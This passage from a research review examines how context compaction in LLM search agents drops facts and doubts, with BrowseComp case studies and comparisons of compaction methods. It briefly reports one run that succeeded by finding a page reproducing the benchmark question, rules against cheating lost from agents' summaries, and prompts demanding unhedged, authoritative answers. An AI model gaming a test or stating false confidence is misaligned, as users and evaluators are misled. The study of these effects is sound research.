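Some evidence suggests that the action limit is not the only cause of failure. Successful search continuations used a median of 55% of their allowance, so searches with a good summary often finished well within the limit. Chen and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the number of actions allowed and accuracy within any of the three cuts (correlations of 0.15, 0.00 and 0.35). However, each group had only 26 or 27 questions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect, and the questions with the largest allowances were also those on which the reference run took longest.

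Chen and colleagues did not run the executor from the same point with its full history and under the same limit, which would have settled much of this. They argue that three successes in three attempts make ordinary variation an unlikely cause of failure, but those attempts did not have to finish within the length of a particular earlier run. Their experiment therefore supports two causal claims: that a summary helps a search agent compared with starting again, and that some compactors write much more useful summaries than others. It does not show how much accuracy an agent loses when a summary replaces its full history.

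A smaller doubt is whether each score averages three continuations per summary, as the paper says. Every search score, overall and at each cut, corresponds to a whole number of questions, such as 49 out of 79 for Claude Opus 5, but averages of three runs would usually include thirds of a question. The scores may reflect a single outcome per question, which would make any individual case, including Case B, less reliable than the description suggests.

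The labels also come mostly from a model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which compiled the lists, judged the summaries and was itself one of the twelve compactors. Chen and colleagues hid the compactors' names from it, checked automatically that its quotations were genuine and reviewed a subset by hand, but they do not report how often the human reviewers agreed with it. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the best model-based method matched an expert's choice among six causes of failure only 55% of the time. Checking whether a summary contains a listed fact is easier than finding the cause of a failed run, so the figures for preserved and omitted items are probably more reliable than the labels for critical omissions, which require a judgement of importance.

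Other studies did compare compressed histories with full ones. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) started an agent from 590 points in simulated app tasks, with and without compaction, and let it take up to five further actions. They found more blocked and repeated actions with compaction. For search, the losses appear small. *SUMONE* (2026) reports that an agent working from summaries scored 0.48 on DeepSearchQA, against 0.52 with its full history, on a scale where 1 means complete and entirely correct answers. The summaries also reduced the text the agent read over a run from 2.83 million tokens to 591,000. Belcak and colleagues measured similarly small losses on FRAMES.

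The two search comparisons use different questions and models, and they measure whole runs, in which an agent that loses a fact early has time to find it again. They are the better guide to what an ordinary search agent loses. CompAct-Bench's late cuts better represent an agent that compacts its history shortly before answering.

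## How a tentative finding becomes a conclusion

A summary can state a claim without the doubt attached to it. In the crane example, only hearsay links Marrow to the crane. If the summary reads "Marrow designed the steam crane at Port Harrick", the executor will probably answer "Marrow" without checking. In one respect this is worse than omitting the claim, because the executor may notice a missing fact and search again.

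Chen and colleagues call this error premature commitment. It occurs when a summary presents a hypothesis as settled, although the history left it unresolved and there is no new evidence. Repeating confidence already present in the history does not count. For example, if the agent was already convinced that Marrow designed the crane, the compactor would not make this error by repeating that belief.

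In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which replaced the histories of successful runs with summaries, premature commitment appeared in 56.7% of the failures that ended early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. The gap fits the idea that overconfident summaries make agents stop too soon, but it is weak evidence. The percentages for all six kinds of error in the early failures correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 67, so there were probably only 67 early failures, and an 11-point gap could be chance. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often premature commitment appeared in successful runs.

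Premature commitments in summaries are also only weakly linked to what executors did next. In 45.9% of failed runs, the executor acted on an unresolved hypothesis as if it were established. This was only 5.2 percentage points more common when the summary contained a premature commitment, but 10.5 points more common when the summary had changed or lost one of the task's requirements. Many premature commitments may concern details that don't affect the answer, but the effect can be large in individual cases.

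### Twelve summaries of one search result

One BrowseComp question, which Chen and colleagues call Case C, asks for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s. The new school had a Latin name, and its town had a history going back to the second half of the 19th century.

The agent's tenth round of searching returned Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, formed in 1991 when St Ann's College for girls merged with a Christian Brothers' school for boys. The merger and the date fit the question, but Emmanuel is a Hebrew name, and Warrnambool is older than the town in the question. In the reference run, the agent didn't accept Emmanuel, and after 31 more actions it answered with the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy, which had become part of Veritas College in Springs, South Africa, in 1992.

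The cut came immediately after the Emmanuel result. Up to then the agent had written only queries, with no reasoning between them, so the history contained no opinion of Emmanuel that a compactor could copy. Each of the twelve compactors had to form its own:

| Treatment of Emmanuel in the summary | Summaries | Usual result | Example of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as the answer | 3 | Wrong | Submitted St Ann's College after 2 actions |
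| Leading match, with minor reservations | 3 | Wrong | Dropped Emmanuel, submitted another wrong school after 6 actions |
| Candidate with a clearly recorded doubt | 4 | Wrong | Dropped Emmanuel, submitted another wrong school after 22 actions |
| One of several leads, or no candidate favoured | 2 | Correct | Rejected two poor matches, then found Veritas College |

GLM 5.3 Flash put its finding under the heading "Answer Identified". The executor ran one check, said all the details were confirmed and submitted St Ann's, although the original question, which required a Latin name, was still in its context. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's summary removed the conflicts by describing Emmanuel as a name of Latin origin and Warrnambool as a port of the 1850s gold rush. That summary also led to a wrong answer after two actions.

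When a summary recorded the doubt, the executor avoided that answer but usually still gave a wrong one. Kimi K3's summary noted that Emmanuel is Hebrew, and the executor immediately looked elsewhere. In its second action it also ruled out Columba Catholic College, because it was formed by merging three schools, and only in 1998. Twenty actions later, with nine left, it submitted the name of Columba's girls' school anyway. The run from GPT-5.6-Sol's summary followed the same pattern. Noting doubt about one candidate evidently doesn't make an executor apply the same standard to the next.

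Both correct answers came from summaries that kept several possibilities open, but only the success with Gemini 3.8 Flash's summary is good evidence that this helps. Using that summary, the executor rejected Columba for the right reason, tried "Veritas" together with South African mining towns, and had the answer after seven actions. With Claude Opus 5's summary, the executor succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

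All twelve summaries also repeated an assumption of the agent's. In its second round of searching, the agent added the words "gold rush town", which are not in the question, and it kept using them. The compactors then treated the gold rush as one of the clues. This made Columba look like a better match than it was, because its town, Charters Towers, had a gold rush. The assumption may also have helped the Gemini run, since Springs is a mining town.

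### Hasty answers from faithful summaries

An executor can commit too early even when the summary is accurate. The task in Chen and colleagues' Case D is to find which of three physical therapists who co-authored a study presented education sessions at a professional conference in a particular year. The question identifies the year and the study only through clues about a journalist, her award and an article she wrote in 2023.

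At the cut, the agent had spent thirty rounds trying to confirm the award for the wrong journalist. All twelve summaries reported this accurately, and every executor soon dropped her and found the right journalist and one of the therapists. Eleven then assumed that the other two therapists were his usual co-authors, and submitted one of the three names after using 29 to 70 of the 140 actions allowed. Some submitted a name after noting that only spam pages linked it to the conference. In the reference run, the agent had seen the same spam, looked for independent confirmation and found an archived list of presenters, which included none of the three but did include another colleague, Nathan Hellyer.

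The executor had solved this question in all three attempts with its full history, so bad luck probably does not explain eleven failures out of twelve. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summaries did not convey an unwritten policy of testing a plausible chain of clues against the decisive clue. The full history may have helped because it contained thirty rounds in which the agent refused to accept an unconfirmed award, and a model tends to continue in the same way as the text before it. A summary can state that the award is unconfirmed without giving the model that example to follow. No experiment has tested this explanation.

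### A rejected candidate that came back

A summary can also cause the opposite error by reopening a question that the agent had settled. In Case F, the agent has to name the guarantor (the author who takes overall responsibility) of a clinical trial article with seven authors. The researchers excluded 63 of the people interested in taking part. The agent found an article on exercise for cancer patients that seemed to match the number excluded, but noticed that it had eight authors and decided to look for another article. The agent's context was cut one action later.

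All twelve summaries recorded the eight authors, but they gave the article a different status:

| Status of the article in the summary | Summaries | Led to the correct answer | Actions used when correct (limit 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, look elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 4, 28 and 36 |
| Mismatch listed, no next step | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Still open | 8 | 3 | 22 to 36 |

Kimi K3's summary, for example, suggested that the count might leave out one author. After GPT-5.6-Sol's summary, the executor went back to the article to look for its guarantor and its authors' qualifications, and later ran out of actions. Adding caveats everywhere therefore doesn't fix overconfidence. The summary needs to present each statement with the same certainty or doubt it had before, and to keep rejected statements marked as rejected.

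Chen and colleagues conclude that the article's status distinguished the searches that succeeded quickly from those that ended in exhaustion. The pattern is suggestive, but if status made no difference, the four summaries in the first two rows would still all have been among the seven successes about 7% of the time. Two of the three "rejected" summaries also led to searches as long as those that followed "open" summaries. The four-action run was quick mainly because its first query, which used the question's wording, returned the right article.

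### What confidence is worth halfway through

If an agent is confident in a candidate answer when its history is compacted, a faithful summary will preserve that confidence. Whether this is harmless depends on how well the agent can judge its own progress. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models output a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step of searches on BrowseComp and two other benchmarks. The setup condensed the pages the agents opened but not their histories.

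At the last step, a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run with an average probability of 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. At the halfway point this probability was no higher than 0.60, and after 90% of the run it was still below 0.70. Combining confidence with measures based on the models' token probabilities distinguished successes from failures no better than confidence alone.

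Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, the agent wrote something like "let me try a different approach" at least once, and it did so an average of 8.5 times per run. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over its first four searches, although the fourth produced a useful lead. These early figures were for approaches that it soon abandoned. Its confidence then rose to 95 as it read about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and checked the clues.

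A summary written in the middle of a run should therefore present the leading candidate as a guess, even if the agent sounded sure. A compactor that copies that certainty makes no error by Chen and colleagues' definition, but the executor then starts from a judgement that was barely better than chance. The agent would often have revised that judgement if it had kept its full history. Nobody has measured whether a summary makes such revisions rarer, although Zhu and colleagues found that agents kept following the earlier line of search until they received a message that the summary might be wrong.

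### Losing the claim or only its doubt

The most controlled evidence on how doubts disappear comes from memory systems, which condense notes and conversations so that an assistant can use them later. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) uses the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes who made it, how sure they were or when it held. In a set of stored notes that Kwon labelled, 55% of those based on conversational hearsay had lost this information, compared with 7% of those based on business email. A search agent that reads forums and local histories probably finds more material like the hearsay than like the email.

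Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, then tested whether a doubt survives better in some forms than in others. The experiment used 60 invented claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine and news, each with a source and a degree of certainty. Kwon wrote every claim in two ways. Applied to the crane, the first would put the doubt in labelled fields:

> The steam crane at Port Harrick was Marrow's design
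> SOURCE: local history society
> CERTAINTY: hearsay

The second would put the same words in brackets:

> The steam crane at Port Harrick was Marrow's design (per local history society; hearsay)

A model then had to condense this note and seven unrelated ones into a total of either 25 or 12 words. Both versions of the note appeared in the same position among the same other notes, with the same instruction. With two word limits and three repeats, each version had 360 trials per model. A model acting as a separate reader saw only the stored text and the claim, and judged whether the text presented the claim as doubtful, presented it as fact or left it out. The last column below gives the share of claims kept in the text that were no longer presented as doubtful.

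| Model and form | Kept with doubt | Stored as bare fact | Dropped | Surviving claims without their doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, labelled | 109 (30.3%) | 52 | 199 | 32% |
| Haiku 4.5, bracketed | 52 (14.4%) | 80 | 228 | 61% |
| Sonnet 4.5, labelled | 202 (56.1%) | 29 | 129 | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5, bracketed | 147 (40.8%) | 90 | 123 | 38% |

Labels raised the share of claims kept with their doubt by about 15 percentage points on both models. The gain was spread across many claims. On Haiku, 37 claims did better with labels, 2 did better with brackets and 21 tied. On Sonnet, the split was 30 to 8, with 22 ties.

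For a search agent, storing a tentative claim as fact is usually more dangerous than dropping it. On Sonnet, the two forms led to almost equal numbers of dropped claims, so the benefit of labels came entirely from fewer claims being stored as fact. On Haiku, about half the benefit came from this and half from fewer dropped claims.

Kwon wrote 50 of the 60 claims after the first ten showed no clear effect, so the new claims may have suited the hypothesis. To check, Kwon wrote another 60 and published a prediction and a decision rule before running them on Haiku. Labels kept the doubt in 28.6% of trials and brackets in 13.1%. Labels did better on 38 claims and brackets on one. This largely rules out selection after the fact, although Kwon wrote both sets.

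The reason labels work is less clear. They make a note slightly longer, so Kwon also tested a bracketed note with an irrelevant sentence that made it longer than the labelled version. The extra length didn't help either model. When notes differed only in whether they had labels, the labels added 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Putting the doubt in a full sentence instead of a short phrase added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet. The advice that holds for both models is to state the doubt explicitly.

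Labels did worst when sources disagreed. One claim was that a company's Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the sales team had named Helsinki while the account plan named Berlin. A single source field has to hold both, so the disagreement gets compressed into a phrase again. For the seven claims of this kind, labels had an advantage of 12 points on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet. This is a serious weakness for search, where a claim often matters because two pages contradict each other. A format with room for several sources might solve this, but Kwon didn't test one.

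The experiment has other limitations. One author wrote all the synthetic notes, and both models come from Anthropic. The word limits are extreme, since 25 words for eight notes leaves about three words each. With looser limits the effect was small, and a search agent's 2,000-token summary has room for many qualifications. In the main results, each model judged its own output. Kwon's 50 hand judgements agreed with the model's in 86% of cases, and a word-matching program also favoured labels on both models.

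Labels are still worth trying in search because they take little effort to add. Zhu and colleagues already use something similar. The state their agents pass between attempts includes a source and a verification mark for every fact, although the researchers didn't compare this with the same information in prose. But labels preserve a doubt only if somebody wrote it down. In Case C the history contained no assessment of Emmanuel College, so a compactor with a certainty field would have had to supply its own. The three compactors that declared the answer found might well have written "confirmed".

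### Formal language in place of hesitation

Summaries don't simply replace cautious words with confident ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) examines 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on medical subjects, of which one author had labelled 64 fake and 10 real. A language model classified each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of its transcript.

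| Version of the transcript | Fake videos passed as real (of 64) | Real videos called fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 6 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Selected medical sentences | 9 | 4 |

With summaries, the model accepted half of the fake videos. With full transcripts it accepted far fewer, but it called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including most of the real ones. If fake and real videos are weighted equally as groups, accuracy is 69% with full transcripts and 65% with summaries. The summaries therefore seem to have increased the model's general willingness to accept videos much more than they reduced its ability to tell real from fake. This comparison is rough because only ten of the videos were real.

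Wake and colleagues also counted expressions of uncertainty. Conversational ones, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", fell by roughly four-fifths as a share of all words. Formal ones, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not enough to make up the difference. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, while institutional and technical terms as a group became more common. The summaries resembled polished explanations, which may have made false claims look more authoritative even without stronger wording.

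Overconfidence is hard to detect by counting hedges, because a speaker's "kind of" is often only a habit of speech, so deleting it may remove no doubt about the claim, and a formal "possibly" may convey doubt well. Changes in hedging can't explain all of the errors. The version with selected sentences kept the original wording and showed no significant change in hedging, yet the model accepted nine fake videos. In a check of eight videos, the selection had missed 77% of the medically relevant sentences, so missing context may have contributed. The summaries came from a small model released in 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

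### Instructions that ask for a confident answer

A doubt that survives compaction can still disappear when the model writes the answer. Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025) built COMPASS, a system for long research tasks. One model searches, a second monitors it and a third writes short briefs for both. The briefs must include verified facts, corrections of earlier mistakes and a list of "Open Items", which the program stores in its notes.

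When the monitor decides that the search is finished, an "Answer Synthesizer" receives these notes and the latest part of the record. Wan and colleagues instruct it to write in "concise, authoritative natural language", avoid hedging such as "insufficient information", and give its "strongest synthesis". They also tell it to give priority to verified findings and allow a one-line justification that cites evidence. But if the notes listed the crane's designer as an open item, a model following these instructions would probably still answer "Marrow", and the reader would not learn that the point was open. Wan and colleagues present their instructions as demonstrations to adapt to each benchmark, and didn't test how this wording affects the answers.

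Other search agents have similar instructions. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told theirs, in *BrowseConf*, to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that it could not find one. Chen and colleagues told the executor to verify pending leads and finish when it had a "confident final answer". In Case C, the executors that submitted St Ann's after two actions had received summaries with no pending leads to verify, and they wrote that they had "a confident answer".

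This makes sense on a benchmark that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves the expected score. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the agent should answer only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. Telling the agent never to hedge is appropriate only if a wrong answer does almost no harm compared with the good a correct one does, which is rarely true for someone who will act on the answer.

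### Does a summary make the agent more confident?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a search agent's stated confidence on the same questions with and without a condensed history. The closest evidence comes from Ou and colleagues, who had agents make up to ten attempts at a search, stopping once their stated confidence reached a threshold. In one version each new attempt started from nothing, and in another it started with a summary of the previous attempt that listed key names, contradictions and unfinished reasoning.

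| Model and benchmark | Fresh start: accuracy | Fresh start: attempts | With summary: accuracy | With summary: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp | 52.1% | 3.76 | 48.7% | 3.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-zh | 51.6% | 2.32 | 49.2% | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | 41.3% | 5.67 | 40.1% | 5.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-zh | 59.2% | 3.43 | 53.4% | 3.74 |

Agents with summaries were less accurate than agents starting fresh in all four comparisons, but needed fewer attempts on average in three of them. This would be expected if summaries raised confidence more than accuracy. However, the differences are mostly small, and the number of attempts is only an indirect measure of confidence. The comparisons also don't include agents given the full history of the earlier attempt.

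Agents can also be overconfident when they keep their full history. When Ou and colleagues' agents stated a confidence of 90 to 94%, they were right at most 53% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and cites a survey's observation that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's stored context grows. If that holds for search, a shorter history could reduce overconfidence in some cases, so it is uncertain whether compression makes agents more or less overconfident.

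Losing information doesn't always lead to false certainty. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Claude model condensed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters and then answered questions about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly, responded that the information was missing for the other 60%, and gave no wrong answers. With 20 questions, a true error rate of up to about 14% is compatible with this result. Tirmazi and colleagues' test on addresses had a different outcome partly because the model had to answer yes or no. The drug test also involved facts that were missing from the summary altogether, which the model could detect. When a summary keeps a claim but drops its qualifications, the model can't detect that anything is missing.

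## When to condense, and what happens when summaries are summarised again

A long search can fill the context window several times. At every compaction after the first, the compactor reads the previous summary together with the steps since then, and writes one new summary that replaces both. If $S_{t-1}$ is the previous summary and $\Delta_t$ the new part of the history, the new summary is

$$S_t = C(S_{t-1}, \Delta_t).$$

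The pages and reasoning behind $S_{t-1}$ are no longer part of the input. If the first summary of the crane search presents Marrow's link to the crane as fact, the next compactor receives it as an ordinary finding and cannot restore the doubt. Any fact the first summary leaves out will also be missing from later summaries unless the agent finds it again.

### How losses add up

Suppose each fact the agent needs has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, regardless of what happened to other facts or in earlier rounds. A fact found before the first compaction then has a $0.9^k$ chance of surviving $k$ rounds, or about 59% for five. If the agent found the same number of facts before each of the five compactions, the fifth summary would contain about 74% of them on average, because the later facts went through fewer rounds.

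The assumption that facts are lost independently is probably poor. Some facts are easier to drop than others. If half of the early facts always survive and the other half survive each round 80% of the time, the first summary keeps 90% of them, but the fifth keeps 66%, compared with 59% if every fact had a 90% chance of surviving each round. Facts may also survive or disappear together. If an answer needs four early facts, each with a 59% chance of reaching the fifth summary, the chance that all four reach it is 12% if they are lost independently, but 59% if the compactor always keeps or drops them as a group. The survival rate may also fall from round to round, because a summary of roughly constant length has to cover a growing history.

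In experiments, repeated summarising has lost information both faster and slower than a constant rate would predict. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, a model summarised an 88-turn conversation containing 20 project decisions, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. More work followed, and the model summarised its summary, then did so again. On average, 91% of the decisions survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If every round had kept 91%, then 83% would have survived two rounds and 75% would have survived three. However, total compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, which may explain part of the loss.

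Salle and colleagues found slower losses when they tracked the three rules against cheating in their programming tasks. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept the same share of what remained, less than 3% would have been left by the tenth, but 36% were. These averages combine very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The averages also come from different sets of runs, because few runs lasted for thirty compactions.

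*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that facts can disappear together. Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that a program then deleted. The agent spent the rest of the session auditing code files, during which its context was compacted 108 times. The first summary contained none of the ten facts. Much later, one of the agent's own file searches happened to return them to its context. The next two summaries contained all ten, and the one after that contained none. In a second run, a program reinserted the facts after every compaction, yet 85 of 138 summaries still omitted them all. No summary in either run kept only some of them. The facts came as one block and had little to do with the audit, so evidence from several web pages would probably not be kept or lost together so consistently.

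Repeated summarisation can also preserve errors. In the second run, the agent lost track of its plan and invented a "Phase 52" in an audit with sixteen phases, and its summaries carried the false numbering forward. In a pilot run, the first summary included a claim that the agent had retained all ten facts, but none of the facts themselves.

### How a new summary weakens recent steps

It is hard to judge one summary in a long chain by the final answer, because, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, many later actions and compactions also affect the result. Min and colleagues instead examined what an agent does next. Their agent, MiniMax-M3, wrote its own summaries while working in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, such as a payment service, that agents operate by writing code. At each decision between one compaction and the next, they prepared four versions of the context:

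- the full history
- the previous summary, followed by the new steps in full
- the updated summary, which covers the new steps
- the previous summary without the new steps

All four versions ended with the same later steps, so the agent faced the same decision each time. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from each version without carrying them out. They then measured the difference between versions as the share of actions that would have to change to match the mix under the full history. For example, if the full history led to 18 searches and 6 page openings, and another version led to 12 of each, the difference would be 6 out of 24, or 0.25.

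After a correction for sampling noise, the difference was 0.149 with the new steps in full, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 without the new steps. Summarising the new steps therefore removed about 60% of their effect on the agent's next action. The experiment doesn't show whether the summaries omitted important details, misdescribed the agent's progress or contained the right information in a form the agent used poorly. In the crane search, this weaker effect could lead the agent to look for Lorne again even though its summary mentions the obituary that ruled him out.

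Agents with summaries also had trouble finishing. Min and colleagues went back to the last decision in runs that had included a compaction and sampled ten next actions from each of three contexts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary, 77.2% when it had only the most recent steps, and 66.6% when it had the full history. The runs with compaction had actually ended at these points, so testing there should, if anything, have favoured the summaries.

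Results also became less consistent. Without compaction, the agent solved 77.4% of 168 test tasks in both of two attempts and 94.0% in at least one. With a standard compaction instruction and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it solved 59.5% in both and 83.3% in at least one. The share of tasks it solved in only one of the two attempts therefore rose from about 17% to 24%.

In AppWorld, unlike in web search, an agent can query the apps again for anything it has read. Losing facts should therefore do less harm, which is why Min and colleagues suspect that summaries also obscure how far the agent has got. Being able to query again also helps explain why simply deleting older steps did well. With limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, keeping only the latest steps matched or slightly beat summarising. Summaries did much better only at the tightest limit, at 72.8% against 42.2%.

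In web search, much of what the agent has worked out exists only in its history, so summaries should have a larger advantage over deletion, and their omissions should also do more harm. The trouble with finishing may apply less to search, because it was worst on tasks that end without an answer, and a search question always requires one. In Chen and colleagues' Case C, several executors finished too early.

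A better compaction instruction can prevent some of this damage. At each of 12 compaction points, Min and colleagues generated three summaries and ranked them by how many extra errors and repeated actions followed. A model then used the best and worst summaries to rewrite the instruction. The new instruction raised success on the test tasks from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction. With another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, it raised success from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% without compaction.

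### Waiting for a line of enquiry to finish

An agent that compacts less often has fewer chances to lose a fact, but it works with longer histories and so suffers more from context rot. According to *Slipstream* (2026), this is why deployed systems usually compact well before the window is full. Compacting too often also has drawbacks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined data-analysis agents that rewrote their memory at every step. On short tasks, agents that tended to stop early lost 8 points. The extra writing also raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, even though each request was shorter.

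Most systems compact at a fixed number of tokens, whatever the agent is doing at that moment. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains coding agents to compact at the end of a stage, for example after finding the cause of a fault and before repairing it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, apply a similar idea to search without training the model. Their system, SelfCompact, periodically asks the agent four questions about its own history:

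1. Has it finished a unit of work, such as a search whose results it can now see? A last message like "Let me now check" means no.
2. Can it reduce the essentials to three to five facts, each with an exact quotation? The answer should be no if the history's value lies in many small findings, such as a list of failed queries.
3. Has it found a new fact or refined its question since the last summary?
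4. Is it stuck, meaning that at least three of its last four searches found nothing new?

The agent must support every "yes" with evidence from the history. If it answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth, it writes a summary and continues from that. Otherwise the program removes the questions and the search continues. In the crane example, the agent would not compact while it still planned to look up Lorne. It could compact once the obituary had ruled him out, because a few quotations would cover the book, the crane and the obituary.

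Li and colleagues compared SelfCompact with simpler methods that act when the history reaches 30% of the context window. On 150 BrowseComp questions, accuracy and cost per question were:

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 30.1% ($0.14) | 47.2% ($0.19) | 42.7% ($0.27) |
| Delete the whole history | 31.6% ($0.03) | 52.7% ($0.05) | 45.5% ($0.08) |
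| Keep the last three turns | 33.5% ($0.05) | 54.5% ($0.06) | 49.8% ($0.06) |
| Summarise at 30% | 35.4% ($0.06) | 55.3% ($0.07) | 51.6% ($0.14) |
| SelfCompact | 41.2% ($0.10) | 59.3% ($0.09) | 57.9% ($0.11) |

SelfCompact was 4.0 to 6.3 points more accurate than summarising at 30%, although it cost more for two of the three models. On BrowseComp-Plus, its advantage was concentrated in the hardest questions, with difficulty measured by how much text the model wrote without compaction. The advantage also depended on the four questions the model had to answer about whether to summarise. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise whenever it chose without answering them, it averaged 41.0% across three search benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for SelfCompact and 41.5% for summarising at 30%.

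Part of the gain may come from better summaries rather than better timing. In the algorithm as printed, the agent lists the essential facts with quotations when it answers the four questions, and those answers remain in its context while it writes the summary. The summary may still omit the quotations, because SelfCompact uses the ReSum instruction, which doesn't ask for sources.

Under the reported settings, the four questions can trigger a summary only if the run has not had one yet, so the experiments provide little evidence about when to summarise a summary. The questions also take effect only once the history reaches 40,000 tokens, while a separate rule forces a summary at 30% of the context window. For GLM-4.7-Flash, 30% is 38,400 tokens, so the questions could never have triggered a summary. Yet the paper reports that they triggered summaries before the 30% mark for all three models,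 so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

Whether a stuck agent should wait before condensing is also debatable. Li and colleagues worry that a summary would hide the lack of progress, but their rule for mathematics problems lets a stuck model compact if it can name its next step. Xia and colleagues found that fruitless steps make agents more likely to give up, which suggests that a fresh start could help in search too. No experiment has compared the two rules on search.

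### Learning which steps are safe to replace

SelfCompact decides when to replace the whole history, whereas *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decides separately for each past step. It labels a step KEEP if the agent still needs its full details and READY if a summary can replace it. The label can change during a run. For example, an error message is KEEP while the agent is diagnosing the fault and may become READY once the agent has recorded the cause.

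A language model created the labels by examining recorded runs at successive points. It could mark a step READY only if the history up to that point justified the label, and it could use later events only to reject the label. A second review then found the earliest safe point for each step. Of the 244,526 labels, 15,633 (6.4%) were READY.

Wang and colleagues then trained a small classifier, which they call a router, to predict the labels from a language model's internal representation of the step and the agent's current situation. The system summarises a group of neighbouring steps if each scores at least 0.60 and the group has at least four steps and 1,000 tokens. The summary replaces the original only if it is shorter.

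The router's AUROC was 0.71, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen READY step above a randomly chosen step that was not READY 71% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1, so the router is useful but still makes many mistakes. At one very cautious setting, 72% of the steps it marked READY were labelled READY, but it found only about one in 900 of all READY steps.

Even so, StateComp reduced token use by 52% on 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, while the average score changed only from 0.699 to 0.703. The token count excludes tokens used by the model that supplies the router's input. On a subset of 40 tasks, StateComp scored 0.715 with 43.8 million tokens, SelfCompact scored 0.659 with 62.7 million, and running without compaction scored 0.675 with 75.5 million. Forty tasks are too few to rank the methods with confidence, and none of these results comes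 from a search benchmark. A step labelled READY may also contain evidence that someone checking the answer would need, since the label covers only what the agent needs to continue.

### Predicting which compactions will do harm

If an agent's recent behaviour showed that a compaction was about to do harm, the system could postpone it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, tested whether recent behaviour predicts harm, using the 590 AppWorld compaction points released by Min and colleagues. They called a compaction harmful if the agent's next three actions included more errors or repeated calls, on average, with the summary than with the context it replaced. By this measure, 344 were harmful.

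In one case, the agent had just read a page of payment requests. When it had its earlier history, it asked for the next page, found it empty and continued with the data it already had, making no errors or repeated calls in its first three actions. When it had the summary instead, in four of five attempts it hit an error involving program variables that the summary described, then fetched the first page again. Search has no close equivalent of the variable error, but search agents also repeat work they have already done.

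Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to predict harm from information available before each compaction, including which functions the agent had called, how many steps it had taken and what it had last observed. On tasks it had not seen in training, the best model had an AUROC of 0.66, meaning it would rank a harmful compaction as riskier than a harmless one about two times in three. Using this model to block the riskiest 20% of compactions would avoid about 25% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% for blocking at random.

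Harm is hard to predict partly because the measure of it is noisy, with only three to five attempts per context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the attempts at each point in half and used one half to predict harm in the other, which gave an AUROC of only 0.72. The best model scored 0.64 against the same half. On this evidence, past behaviour gives some information about harm, but too little for a useful rule.

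On the same task, first compactions led to about 0.27 more errors or repeated calls over the next three actions than later ones did. Losses could still accumulate, because first compactions were compared with the full history, while later ones were compared with a context that already contained a summary. Any loss from earlier rounds was therefore present in both contexts and didn't show up in the difference between them.

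The data come from one model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and omit the order of the agent's earlier actions and the text of the summaries. A model that reads its own history, as in SelfCompact, has more information and might predict harm better. Postponing a compaction may also only delay the harm, which a test covering the next few actions cannot detect.

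## Checking an answer when only the summary is visible

A verifier, the model or person checking a search agent's answer, can ask whether the answer is right, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the search was sound. Each question needs different material, but the verifier may have only a summary.

Suppose that the agent in the crane example answers "Marrow" and hands over this useful-facts summary:

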